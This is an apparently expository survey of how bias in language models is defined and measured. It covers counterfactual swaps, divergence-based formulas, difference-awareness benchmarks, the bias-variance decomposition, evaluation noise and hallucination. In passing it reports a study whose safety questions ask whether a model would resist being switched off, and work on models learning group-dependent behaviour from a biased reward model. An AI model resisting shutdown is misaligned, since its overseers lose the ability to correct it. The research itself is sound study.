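Open-ended replies make it harder to decide what should stay the same. A reply about a woman and a reply about a man will differ in their pronouns even if the advice is identical. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, therefore compare the substance and manner of replies:

p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x′)

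Y is the reply, x and x′ are the two versions of the prompt, and H extracts the reply's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. Nobody has a general procedure for computing H, so Demir and colleagues used a reward model's scores instead. A reward model is a program trained to predict which replies people prefer.

The reward model was sensitive to race and gender. When it scored identical replies under both versions of a prompt, the white version got the higher score in 69% of comparisons and the male version in 74%. A reply also scored slightly higher under the version it was written for. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn higher scores, can therefore teach the model to write differently for each group.

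Demir and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in this way. Its replies became more helpful, but the gap between groups widened on a test of yes-or-no decisions such as approving a loan. Four modified training methods slowed the growth of this bias but did not prevent it. One method, which trained the model to give more similar next-word probabilities under both prompts, did well on tests with fixed answers but poorly on open-ended replies, where the model inserted short demographic phrases into otherwise similar text.

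For the open-ended replies, Demir and colleagues used three AI models as judges. Each judge received only one reply and had to assess it against a hypothetical prompt with the other group in it. The judges' scores are therefore indirect evidence about the equation, which compares the replies to two actual prompts.

Rewording alone can change a model's answer, so the effect of swapping a protected attribute has to be compared with the effect of a paraphrase. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference was not statistically significant, so the test gave no evidence that swapping gender affected the answers more than rewording did.

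They propose measuring the excess over a paraphrase:

excess = average of [d(x, x′) − d(x, x″)]

where d is the divergence between the model's output distributions for two prompts, x′ has the attribute swapped and x″ is a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens. When they applied such comparisons to an earlier study of medical advice from two Llama models, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. All five concerned colourful language and none concerned gender.

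The method can still detect bias. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which would reduce its probability from 50% to 38% in an evenly balanced case. Few cases were balanced, so the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, and counting changed answers would have made the model look almost unbiased.

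Paraphrases can also change the meaning of a medical case, so a real effect of the swap has to be larger to be detected. A null result therefore means that the swap had no more effect than rewording, and some bias could still be present. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency-room triage by language models, includes a control that more closely resembles its gender swap. The control changes only the patient's first name, for example from Keisha to Aaliyah, and keeps gender and race the same.

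### Prior inclination

Resnik starts from the dictionary sense of bias as an inclination for or against something that exists before the case at hand. He compares a model's outputs given the input, P(o|a), with its outputs ignoring the input, P(o), and defines bias as the inverse of the divergence between them:

B = D(P(o|a) ‖ P(o))⁻¹

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the input has a large effect on the output, the divergence is large and the bias is small. If the input has no effect, the divergence is zero and the bias is infinite. Bias here means a slant, in the neutral sense.

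The formula can assign a larger bias to a model with a weaker stereotype, which may seem strange to readers who expect it to detect stereotypes. Suppose a model receives equal numbers of requests for stories about engineers and nurses, and makes 10% of the engineers and 90% of the nurses women. Women then make up 50% of the characters overall. For an engineer prompt, D is 0.53 bits and B is about 1.9. Another model, given the same requests, makes 45% of the engineers and 55% of the nurses women. For the same prompt, its D is 0.007 bits and its B is about 138. The second model has the larger bias because the job has less influence on the character's gender.

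B also depends on which prompts people send. If 90% of the requests to the more stereotyped model were for engineers, women would make up 18% of its characters overall. Its B for an engineer prompt would then be about 28 instead of 1.9, though the model had not changed. Resnik doesn't say how to compute the outputs "ignoring the input", and averaging over prompts is only one possibility.

For harmful bias, he proposes a second formula:

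B_h = D(P(o|r_f(a)) ‖ P(o|r_n(a)))⁻¹

Here r_f(a) is the model's internal representation of the input, and r_n(a) is the same representation with any information that would be wrong to use, such as a protected attribute, removed. Resnik describes harmful bias as the extent to which outputs arise from unacceptable uses of information. The formula gives the reverse, because if the removed information has no effect, the two distributions are the same, D is zero and the harmful bias is infinite.

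In a hypothetical hiring example, a model recommends a candidate half the time when gender is removed. When gender is included, one version of the model recommends the candidate 60% of the time and another 90%. The divergences are 0.03 and 0.53 bits, so the printed formula gives harmful biases of about 34 and 1.9. The version that relies more on gender therefore gets the lower score. Both Resnik's preprint and the published article include the exponent of −1, which he probably carried over from the general formula. Without the exponent, the scores equal the divergences and the formula matches his description.

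The corrected formula is another divergence from a reference distribution, in this case what the same model would write if it lacked the unacceptable information. That reference is difficult to estimate because nobody can simply delete gender from a model's internal representation. An evaluator could instead remove it from the prompt, as *EQUITRIAGE* does with a version of each case without name or gender. But other details may still reveal the attribute, as the red car did.

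### Two hard cases

The definitions differ most clearly when a model ignores a group difference or when it should respond to one. In the first hypothetical case, a model makes every engineer a man, even when the user asks for a woman. In the second, a 60-year-old patient asks whether to discuss prostate cancer screening with a doctor. The model says yes to male patients and no to female patients, who have no prostate. The table also includes a model that gives the reverse advice.

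| Measure | Every engineer a man | Correct screening advice | Reversed screening advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivDist, equal-shares reference | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DivDist, reference suited to the question | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total variation distance after a gender swap | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Resnik's general bias | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| His harmful bias, as printed | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| His harmful bias, without the exponent | 0 | 1 | 1 |

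The figures for general bias are calculated assuming that every prompt in the engineer case is about an engineer and that half the patients are men. For harmful bias, gender or sex counts as unacceptable information, and a model without information about the patient's sex is assumed to recommend screening half the time. The suited reference is equal shares of men and women in the engineer case, and recommending screening only for men in the screening case.

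The engineer model gets a perfect score on the gender swap because it always gives the same output. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not measure how good a predictor is. Huang and colleagues noticed a similar danger when they trained models to produce similar internal representations for swapped words. In the extreme, such a model would ignore those words and be "completely fair", but its text would no longer suit the prompt.

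Swapping the occupation could reveal the engineer model's bias, but only if the model wrote about other professions differently. If it also made every nurse a man, swapping "engineer" for "nurse" would show no difference either.

General bias is infinite for the engineer model. It would also be infinite for a model that made exactly half its engineers women whatever the prompt, because both models ignore their input. The formula measures how rigid the choice is, not whether it is fair.

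For screening advice, the swap test has the opposite defect, because it gives the correct model the largest possible distance. Requiring equal shares would also count the correct advice as bias. One remedy is to stop treating sex as protected for this question, which Kusner and colleagues allow because they take the list of protected attributes as given. In Resnik's corrected formula, sex would then count as acceptable information, so r_n(a) would equal r_f(a) and the harmful bias would be zero. With the exponent as printed, the harmful bias would be infinite for correct advice.

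This remedy permits too much, because once sex counts as acceptable information, the model with the reversed advice also has zero harmful bias, even though it recommends screening for the wrong patients. Of the measures in the table, only DivDist with a suitable reference distinguishes the correct advice from the reversed advice, since the reference has to specify the right answer for each group. The others only measure how much an answer depends on the group or the prompt.

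The repaired definition handles both cases the same way because its reference can change with the prompt. For stories about engineers, it could require equal shares of men and women when the user leaves the gender open, and a woman in every story when the user asks for one. The model's total variation distances from these references would be 0.50 and 1, respectively.

### Difference awareness

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that research on language models has too often treated any difference between groups as unfair. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that a model that ignored group differences could pass 32 of them. Their own tests reward a model for recognizing differences that matter. For instance, US law lets a synagogue prefer Reform Jews to Presbyterians when it hires an executive director.

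They built eight benchmarks, each with 1,000 questions on which the groups should be treated differently and 1,000 on which they should be treated alike. Each question offers two groups and a third option that treats them the same. Two scores summarize the answers:

DiffAware = A / 1,000

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

A is the number of questions in the first set for which the model picks the right group. D and E are the numbers of questions in the second set for which it picks one group or the other when it should pick neither. A model with 600 correct picks and 200 unwarranted ones would have a DiffAware of 0.60 and a CtxtAware of 0.75.

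A model cannot do well on both scores by following a single rule. If it always treats the groups alike, its DiffAware is 0. If it always picks a group, and picks correctly whenever the difference matters, its DiffAware is 1 but its CtxtAware is only 0.50.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Google's Gemma-2 9B and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness benchmarks, but seldom above 0.75 on the new scores. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Adding instructions to be unbiased usually lowered DiffAware. With these instructions, some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer to neither gender. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

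Half the benchmarks consist of factual questions and half of value questions, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. A wrong answer to a factual question may only show that the model lacked the fact, so *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) leaves out the factual half. The value questions have correct answers only if one accepts the values behind them, and Wang and colleagues let users choose which benchmarks to apply.

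These benchmarks include neither hard case. Wang and colleagues exclude prompts such as "The woman worked as…" because such prompts do not specify whether the model should describe the world as it is or as it should be. A request for a story about an engineer has the same ambiguity. Wang and colleagues also say that they do not cover medical reasons for treating groups differently.

Demir and colleagues sorted 2,582 pairs of prompts, including medical questions, into three classes. In "invariant" pairs, both versions should get the same answer. In "dependent" pairs, the attribute changes what a correct answer contains, for example because it alters a health risk. In "agnostic" pairs, the answers can reasonably be the same or different, as with advice before a blind date. Of the 1,144 pairs drawn from a set of health conversations, 881 were invariant, 87 dependent and 176 agnostic. The swap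 test would therefore suit about three quarters of these health questions, but would penalize correct answers to about 8%.

OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the labels under a policy that Demir and colleagues had developed with domain experts. In a further experiment, they trained on all three classes but applied their bias penalty only to the invariant pairs. Ordinary reinforcement learning had reduced the quality of answers to the dependent pairs, but this method preserved it. They call the labels contestable moral judgements and plan to release the prompt pairs without the scoring rubrics, to avoid presenting those judgements as ground truth.

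## How bias differs from random error

The repaired definition averages a model's answers over runs and wordings before comparing them with the reference, so chance variation cancels out and any systematic deviation remains. Statisticians have long made the same distinction by splitting error into bias and variance. Their method suits questions with one right answer but needs some changes when the reference is a distribution, as it is for the engineer stories.

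### Bias squared plus variance

Suppose a model answers the same question many times. Let X be the score of one run, t the target score and m the average of X over all possible runs. The error of a single run is then

X − t = (X − m) + (m − t)

Squaring both sides gives

(X − t)² = (X − m)² + 2(X − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

The next step is to average over runs. The middle term disappears, because m − t is the same in every run and X − m averages to zero. This leaves

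E[(X − t)²] = (m − t)² + E[(X − m)²]

or error = bias² + variance. The bias is the gap between the model's average score and the target. The variance is the average squared distance between a run and the model's own average.

Suppose two hypothetical models are each wrong half the time. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the target is 1. The erratic model gets each question wrong in half its runs, so its average score on each question is 0.5, which gives a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25. The consistent model always gets the same half of the questions wrong. Its variance is 0, and its squared bias is 1 on those questions and 0 on the rest.

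| Model | Bias² | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Consistent | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The two models have the same accuracy but need different remedies. If the erratic model's wrong answers are scattered over several options, the right answer is the most common one, and voting over many runs will select it. Voting doesn't help the consistent model, which gives the same false answers in every run.

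The erratic model has some bias even though its mistakes are random, because random mistakes also pull the average score away from the target. On a single question scored right or wrong, if a model is right in a share c of its runs, its squared bias is (1 − c)², its variance is c(1 − c) and its error is 1 − c. Variance therefore makes up a share c of the error, which equals the model's accuracy and adds no further information.

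The Brier score carries more information because it records which wrong answer the model gave. It treats each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, then sums the squared differences from the list for the correct answer. Suppose a model gets a four-option question right in half its runs, which gives an average error of 1. If it always makes the same mistake, the squared bias and the variance are both 0.50. If it spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, the squared bias falls to 0.33 and the variance rises to 0.67.

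### Variance in reasoning models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used the bias-variance decomposition to ask how very capable AI systems are likely to fail. Such systems might consistently pursue the wrong goal, which would appear as bias, or behave erratically, which would appear as variance. Their main measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of total error that comes from variance.

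For multiple-choice questions, they replaced squared error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Let f be the probabilities a model gives the options in one run, and let y put all the probability on the correct option. Then

average of KL(y‖f) = KL(y‖f̄) + average of KL(f̄‖f)

The term with y and f̄ is the squared bias, and the last term is the variance. Here f̄ is the geometric mean of the probabilities across runs, rescaled to sum to 1.

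For example, suppose a model gives the correct one of two options a probability of 0.9 in one run and 0.5 in another. The geometric means are 0.671 for the correct option and 0.224 for the wrong one, or 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling. The bias term is −log₂ 0.75, or 0.415 bits, and the variance term is 0.161 bits. They add up to 0.576 bits, which is the average of the two runs' errors (0.152 bits and 1 bit). Variance makes up 28% of this average error.

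Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench) and questions about safety-related behaviour, such as whether a model would resist being switched off. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they did this by running each question three times with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt.

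They knew of no unbiased estimator for the KL quantities, so they checked the sample size by drawing 100 answers per question from o3-mini. The averages over all questions stabilized after around 30 samples. Estimates for individual questions did not necessarily stabilize, because further runs can still produce rare answers.

Variance made up more of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Such questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but variance made up much more of their error. On SWE-bench, runs with more actions showed the same pattern. Giving models a larger reasoning budget had a weaker, opposite effect, slightly lowering variance's share of the error for every model except Sonnet 4.

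Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. As size increased, the share of error due to variance fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the rise was noisy.

The forum post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the link with reasoning length may come from the questions. A long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one, whoever is arguing. Splitting the runs on each question by length does not rule this out. The correlation would still hold, but it might not be evidence about the models.

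Another post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects to the measure itself, because the share of error due to variance doesn't measure how large the error is. A broken model that always gives the same answer has no variance, so it counts as perfectly coherent. The invented consistent model also has a variance share of zero, even though half its answers are wrong.

The variance share also depends on how one measures error. Suppose a model answers with a single letter and splits its runs evenly between the right option and one wrong option. The variance share is 50% under the Brier score. Under the KL version, the error would be infinite, so Hägele and colleagues add 10⁻¹² to every probability before rescaling. This makes the share 95%, whereas adding 10⁻³ would make it 79%. The size of the share therefore means little by itself. The trend with reasoning length is more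 reliable because it appeared with both measures.

Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Under the Brier score, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same.

### When varied answers are correct

All these calculations require a target. When Hägele and colleagues removed the answer options from the safety questions, they could still measure how much the replies varied, but not how biased they were. The target can also be a distribution, in which case variation is no longer a fault.

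Suppose a user asks for the result of a fair coin flip. The reference distribution gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. A model that always says heads has no variance, but its total variation distance from the reference is 0.5, the largest possible. A model that says heads half the time has the largest possible variance and a distance of zero.

The model that always says heads and the fair model have the same squared error. If heads scores 1, tails scores 0 and the target is 0.5, every flip is 0.5 from the target, which gives a squared error of 0.25. This error is all bias for the model that always says heads and all variance for the fair model. The fair model therefore has an error-incoherence (the share of error due to variance) of 100%, even though it does what the user asked.

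Current models are often closer to the first case. Zheng and colleagues asked seven models for a coin flip 50 times in each of four languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave one side at least 90% of the time in each language, favouring heads in French and tails in the other three. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave an even split in Spanish but the same side every time in Chinese.

With a distribution as the reference, the thing to judge is the frequency of each answer and not any single run. The decomposition still works if one applies it to the estimated frequency. Let p be the model's true probability of writing about a woman, q the reference probability and p̂ the share of women in n stories. Then

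E[(p̂ − q)²] = (p − q)² + p(1 − p)/n

For the invented engineer model with an equal-shares reference, the expected error is 0.16 + 0.09/n. It is 0.25 with one story and 0.162 with 50, and it never falls below 0.16. For a model that writes about women half the time, the expected error is 0.25/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The term that depends on n is random error from the measurement, while the 0.16 comes from the model.

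Under the repaired definition, the erratic model's unreliability now counts as a systematic deviation, even though nobody can predict which runs will go wrong. For a question with one right answer, the reference gives that answer a probability of 1, and the erratic model is 0.50 away on every question. More runs make the estimate of this distance more precise but don't reduce the distance itself. The consistent model's distance is 1 on half the questions and 0 on the rest, so the two models have the same average distance. Distinguishing them also requires the variance share.

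### Runs, wordings, questions and models

What counts as random depends on what one averages over. The simplest choice is to average over repeated runs of the same prompt. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token, is not a substitute, because the engineer model would then probably always write about a man, which would raise its distance from equal shares from 0.40 to 0.50. It also doesn't guarantee identical results. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which differences in computing infrastructure alone caused accuracy at temperature zero to vary with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

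When researchers average results over several prompt wordings, some of the deviation they would otherwise count as bias counts as random error instead. Xiao and colleagues tried four wordings of their coin-flip prompt, and none was best in every case. Stating the probability of 1 and then of 0 halved Llama's average distance from the requested probabilities, but DeepSeek-V3 did best when the prompt gave only the probability of 1. A researcher who used a single wording would count all of the deviation as bias, including the part due to the wording.

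Xiao and colleagues reduced the deviation itself by changing the task. They gave the model a flip from a coin with known odds and asked it to accept or reject the flip, using rejection sampling, a standard statistical method. Llama's average distance over the four wordings fell from 0.20 to 0.06. Even a perfect sampler would have scored about 0.03, because they collected only 100 flips per probability.

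Whether a model looks biased can depend on whether language is treated as a nuisance to average out or as a condition of interest. In the coin flips that Zheng and colleagues collected, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus said heads 32% of the time in English, 74% in Chinese, 46% in French and 28% in Spanish. The average is 45%, which a fair coin could easily produce in 200 flips, so the model looks fair overall. But each language had 50 flips, and a fair coin flipped 50 times gives between 36% and 64% heads about 97% of the time. English, Chinese and Spanish fall outside that range, so the model looks biased in those three languages.

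Classical statistics usually measures bias by averaging over retrained models. Hägele and colleagues instead keep the model fixed and vary only the prompt's examples and the sampling. Suppose a developer trains the engineer model five times with different random seeds, and the resulting models write about women in 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of stories. The average is 50%, so the training method has no bias relative to equal shares. But four of the five models are biased, and users receive only one of the five. The fixed-model average is therefore the relevant one for claims about a released model.

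Messing's paper shows why the choice matters for error bars. Leaving out several interaction terms, the variance of an average score is roughly

σ²(questions)/N + σ²(wordings)/V + σ²(runs)/(N × V × R)

for N questions, V wordings and R runs of each combination. If a study uses one wording, V is 1, and adding questions never reduces the middle term. The usual formula for error bars ignores that term, so the bars keep shrinking while part of the error stays the same size. In Messing's simulations, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less and less often as the number of questions grew. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

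Messing treats questions, wordings and runs as random samples from a larger population. Researchers choose the temperature, scoring method and model deliberately, so collecting more data does not shrink the effects of those choices. A study has to try several settings and report how the result changes.

The largest source of variation differs from task to task. Messing had three AI judges rate 141 replies to safety prompts. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and wording for less than 0.5%. Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A full design with five wordings, three judges and eight runs cost 120 times as much as the original and reduced the standard error by only a further 5%. On MMLU, which needs no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance.

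Other researchers divide variation differently. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates variance due to the questions from variance due to the model's changing predictions. Repeated runs reduce only the prediction variance, which was usually the larger part when the study compared pairs of models. *Brittlebench* (2026) adds sensitivity to the prompt as a separate part. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same texts, and only 34.4% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the texts. The rest came from systematic differences between providers and from disagreements about particular texts.

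Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, separate these last two kinds of difference from run-to-run noise. They asked ten open models to rate words on 14 scales, such as how concrete or how masculine a word is. The vocabulary came to more than 100,000 words. Each model rated each word five times per scale, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. Their equation for a rating is

y = μ + τ(word) + β(model) + ι(model, word) + ε

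Here μ is the overall mean, and τ is the part of a word's rating that all the models share. Kriegmair and Wulff use "bias" for β, a model's tendency to rate every word higher or lower than the other models do. They use "idiosyncrasy" for ι, a model's stable difference from the other models on a particular word. The term ε is the variation between runs.

On average, shared ratings accounted for 32.1% of the variance, idiosyncrasy for 16.9%, and bias and run-to-run noise for the remaining 51%. Idiosyncrasy ranged from 4.8% for ratings of how positive a word is to 34.0% for ratings of how masculine or feminine it is. Very little of this idiosyncrasy could be chance, because fitting the same equation to simulated data with no idiosyncrasy gave an estimate below 0.033%.

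Kriegmair and Wulff's "bias" is narrower than bias under the repaired definition, which would also count stable disagreements about particular words. It is also measured against the average of the ten models, so if all ten rated "engineer" as equally masculine, that rating would count as shared and not as bias, however far it was from human opinion or from any ideal. They also used one prompt per scale, except that they split positivity and negativity into two questions, so some of the idiosyncrasy may be due to the wording.

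### Measuring against chance

Distances can't be negative, so random error pushes them up instead of averaging out. This is why even a perfectly balanced model averages about 0.056 from equal shares over 50 stories. With K equally likely answers and n draws, the average distance is roughly

√((K − 1) / (2πn))

This is 0.17 for ten answers and 50 draws. Halving it takes four times as many draws, and reducing it to 0.01 with two answers takes about 1,600 draws.

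A test for bias therefore calculates how often an unbiased model would produce a distance at least as large as the observed one. If the invented engineer model makes the engineer a woman in 5 of 50 stories, the distance is 0.40. An unbiased model would reach that distance about four times in a billion tests. If the engineer were a woman in 22 stories, the distance would be 0.06, which is close to what chance produces on average.

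Comparisons across many groups need a different baseline, because some group will always come out highest. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 24 models refused requests to gain power or take it from others, with each request sent in eight languages. It then compared each model's highest and lowest refusal rates by language. Random error would make these two rates differ even if language had no effect.

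To estimate the gap expected by chance, they randomly reassigned the model's eight verdicts on each request (refused or not) to the eight languages and recalculated the gap. This shuffling preserves the number of refusals for each request but breaks any link between refusal and language. They repeated it 2,000 times and used the average gap as the estimate.

The gap between languages is an odds ratio, the odds of refusal in the most refused language divided by the odds in the least refused one. The observed ratio was 1.99 times its chance value for requests to reduce someone else's power, 1.70 times for requests to take power from someone, 1.48 times for requests to gain power at nobody's expense, and 1.65 times for control requests that involved no power. Shuffled data almost never produced gaps this large, so the models treat languages differently. These figures exclude two models whose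 Swahili replies were unusable.

The shuffle can't show whether the cause is the language itself or something about the translations, which only AI assistants had checked. It also tests each model separately, and different models refused different languages. Averaged over the models, refusal rates for the eight languages differed by at most five percentage points for any type of request. Treating the models as repeated samples would therefore suggest that language hardly matters, even though it matters for users of a given model.

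Martorell and colleagues used another baseline for nationality bias, the score expected by chance. When they swapped the countries of the user and the person affected, some verdicts changed towards refusal and some away from it. They measured bias as the absolute difference between the two counts divided by their sum. With only four changed verdicts, this score averages 0.375 by chance. After they subtracted the chance value for each model, the average score was 0.14 for swaps between the American and Chinese sides. For swaps between two neutral countries, it was −0.004, so the correction worked as intended.

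The same logic can separate noise caused by rewording from a persistent fault. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether each of seven models gives probability judgements that are consistent with each other. For example, a model might read several news sources' track records and estimate a probability of 0.70 that a claim is true. In separate conversations, it might estimate a probability of 0.7 that a source is careful, and a probability that the claim is true of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. These answers imply 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, so the direct answer is too low to be consistent with them. Potash measures this gap in log-odds, which gives −0.42 here.

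He asked some questions in three wordings. If σ² is the variance of the gap across wordings, averaging three wordings leaves σ²/3 of noise, which he subtracts:

persistent gap² = average of (mean gap over three wordings)² − σ²/3

China's GLM 5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, and similar rewording noise, 0.53 and 0.50. But GLM's persistent gap was 0.11, while Gemini's was 0.28. Without subtracting the noise, these persistent gaps would have been about 0.33 and 0.40, making the models look much more alike. Potash concludes that averaging several answers would help GLM more than Gemini.

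The 95% intervals for the two persistent gaps overlap (0 to 0.25 for GLM and 0.10 to 0.40 for Gemini), so the contrast is suggestive but not established. Each model also answered each wording only once, so the "rewording noise" includes ordinary variation between runs.

Gemini's persistent gaps were positive on some questions and negative on others. Its average signed gap was only −0.11, so averaging over questions would have hidden most of the fault. Potash also found that a model's gaps were no larger when it reasoned for longer about a reworded question. This suggests that longer reasoning doesn't make every kind of inconsistency worse. It doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues, because they measured variance as a share of error.

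### Random noise with a systematic effect

Random changes to a text can also produce a systematic error in measuring its bias. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined AI judges that decide whether a passage leans towards a stereotype. The study used 3,822 replies to questions about two people, such as which of two employees on a double shift lacked stamina when one was exhausted by noon. Each judge decided whether a reply favoured one person, the other or neither.

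They then added typos or informal spelling, removed punctuation, or combined these changes, and ran the judges again. At realistic levels of noise, changes from neutral to biased verdicts outnumbered the reverse by up to 120 to 1. Because the replies were evenly balanced between neutral and one-sided, noise that affected all verdicts alike would have caused about as many changes in each direction. The imbalance was statistically significant for three of the four judges.

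In one example, a reply mentioned only one of the two people, and the judge rated it neutral before typos were added but as favouring that person afterwards. Ryu and colleagues suggest that the judge has to understand the whole passage to rate it neutral, but can rate it biased from a single fragment that the typos left intact.

The effect depended heavily on the judge. With mixed noise at a realistic level, 12.3% of verdicts changed for Llama 3.1 8B, 6.3% for Qwen3 8B, 2.1% for GPT-5.4 and 1.8% for Gemma 4 12B. More robust judges also had a smaller imbalance, but in the same direction.

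Collecting more passages would not remove this error. Suppose half of the passages are neutral, and typos make a judge call 10% of the neutral passages biased but never make it call a biased passage neutral. The measured share of biased passages rises from 50% to 55%, regardless of how many passages there are. If one group of writers makes more typos than another, its texts could appear more biased even when they are not.

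Ryu and colleagues did not check whether every altered passage kept its meaning, or whether the judges' new verdicts matched a stereotype. Their results therefore show that the verdicts shift in one direction, but not how many are wrong. The results also apply mainly to text people write online, since language models seldom make typos unless a user asks for them.

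## How bias differs from hallucination

Averaging over runs and wordings removes chance variation, but not a false answer that a model gives every time. Most people would call such an answer a hallucination. It can also count as a bias, depending on the reference and how one defines the two terms.

### Definitions of hallucination

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then applied it to any passage in a summary that the source document does not support, even a true one. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source neither confirms nor refutes it. Once models began to answer questions without a source document, the term also came to cover false statements about the world.

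The same reply can count as a hallucination under one of these definitions but not another. Suppose a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply contradicts the source but not the facts, so a researcher who studies summaries might call it a hallucination, while one who studies factual questions might not.

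Liu, Gangal and colleagues try to cover all these uses with one definition. An evaluator first declares a reference world, meaning whatever counts as true for the task, and a policy for resolving conflicts between sources. A function T then labels each claim c in the reply as true, false or unknown. A reply y to a prompt x is a hallucination if

T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in y

For a summary, the reference world is the document being summarized. If an article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations and the summary says it exceeded them, that claim is a hallucination. For a question asked without a document, the reference world is the real world. A model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature has hallucinated, because Jon Fosse won.

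Claims whose truth is unknown do not count as hallucinations, so the definition excludes extrinsic hallucinations unless the evaluator treats the source as complete and anything missing from it as false. A claim of hallucination, like a claim of bias, is therefore incomplete without a stated reference. Hallucination is judged against a reference world, which labels claims as true or false, while bias is judged against a reference distribution, which assigns each answer a probability.

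Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. They divide the plausible replies to each prompt into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E. An admission of ignorance such as "I don't know" is normally valid. The model's error rate is the probability it gives to E, averaged over prompts:

error rate = Σ μ(x) p(E|x)

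Here μ(x) is prompt x's share of all prompts. If E contains only plausible falsehoods, the formula gives the hallucination rate. In one example, DeepSeek-V3, an open model, was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They also prove that a model can be expected to make such errors even if its training data contain none. The proof turns the model into a classifier, which calls a reply valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false replies. The classifier then sorts a test set made up half of valid replies and half of randomly chosen errors. If it misclassifies a share m of them,

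error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from being calibrated at that threshold, and it tends to be small after the initial training on text. For a birthday, V contains the right date and "I don't know", and E contains the 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot recognize the right date for someone whose birthday it never saw. For such people, m can be close to one half, and the error rate is then close to 1.

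The result extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which proved a lower limit on errors about arbitrary facts that does not depend on the quality of the data. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning is based on Alan Turing's method of using the share of items seen once to estimate how much remains unseen.

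Kalai and Vempala's framework does not define truth separately from the training distribution. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates in this framework if it gives any probability to a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. A true statement missing from Wikipedia would therefore count as a hallucination, while a false one copied from it would not. Since language models ordinarily give at least a tiny probability to every possible text, nearly all of them would hallucinate by this definition, much as nearly all are biased under a definition of bias that has no tolerance.

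### Truth and proportions

The usual distinction is that hallucination is a property of one output and bias is a property of a distribution of outputs. This works well for individual replies. The claim about Murakami is false regardless of what the model writes in other runs, but a perfectly balanced model could still write one story about a male engineer.

The contrast is less clear for rates, because a hallucination rate is also calculated from the output distribution. But it uses only the total probability of the false answers. If a model moves probability from one true answer to another, its hallucination rate stays the same, while its distance from the reference may change. For a single prompt, with a reference that gives no probability to false answers, the total variation distance splits into two parts:

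TV(p, q) = p(E|x) + Σ max(p(y|x) − q(y|x), 0)

The first term is the hallucination rate. The sum, which runs over only the valid answers, measures how much the model overuses some of them.

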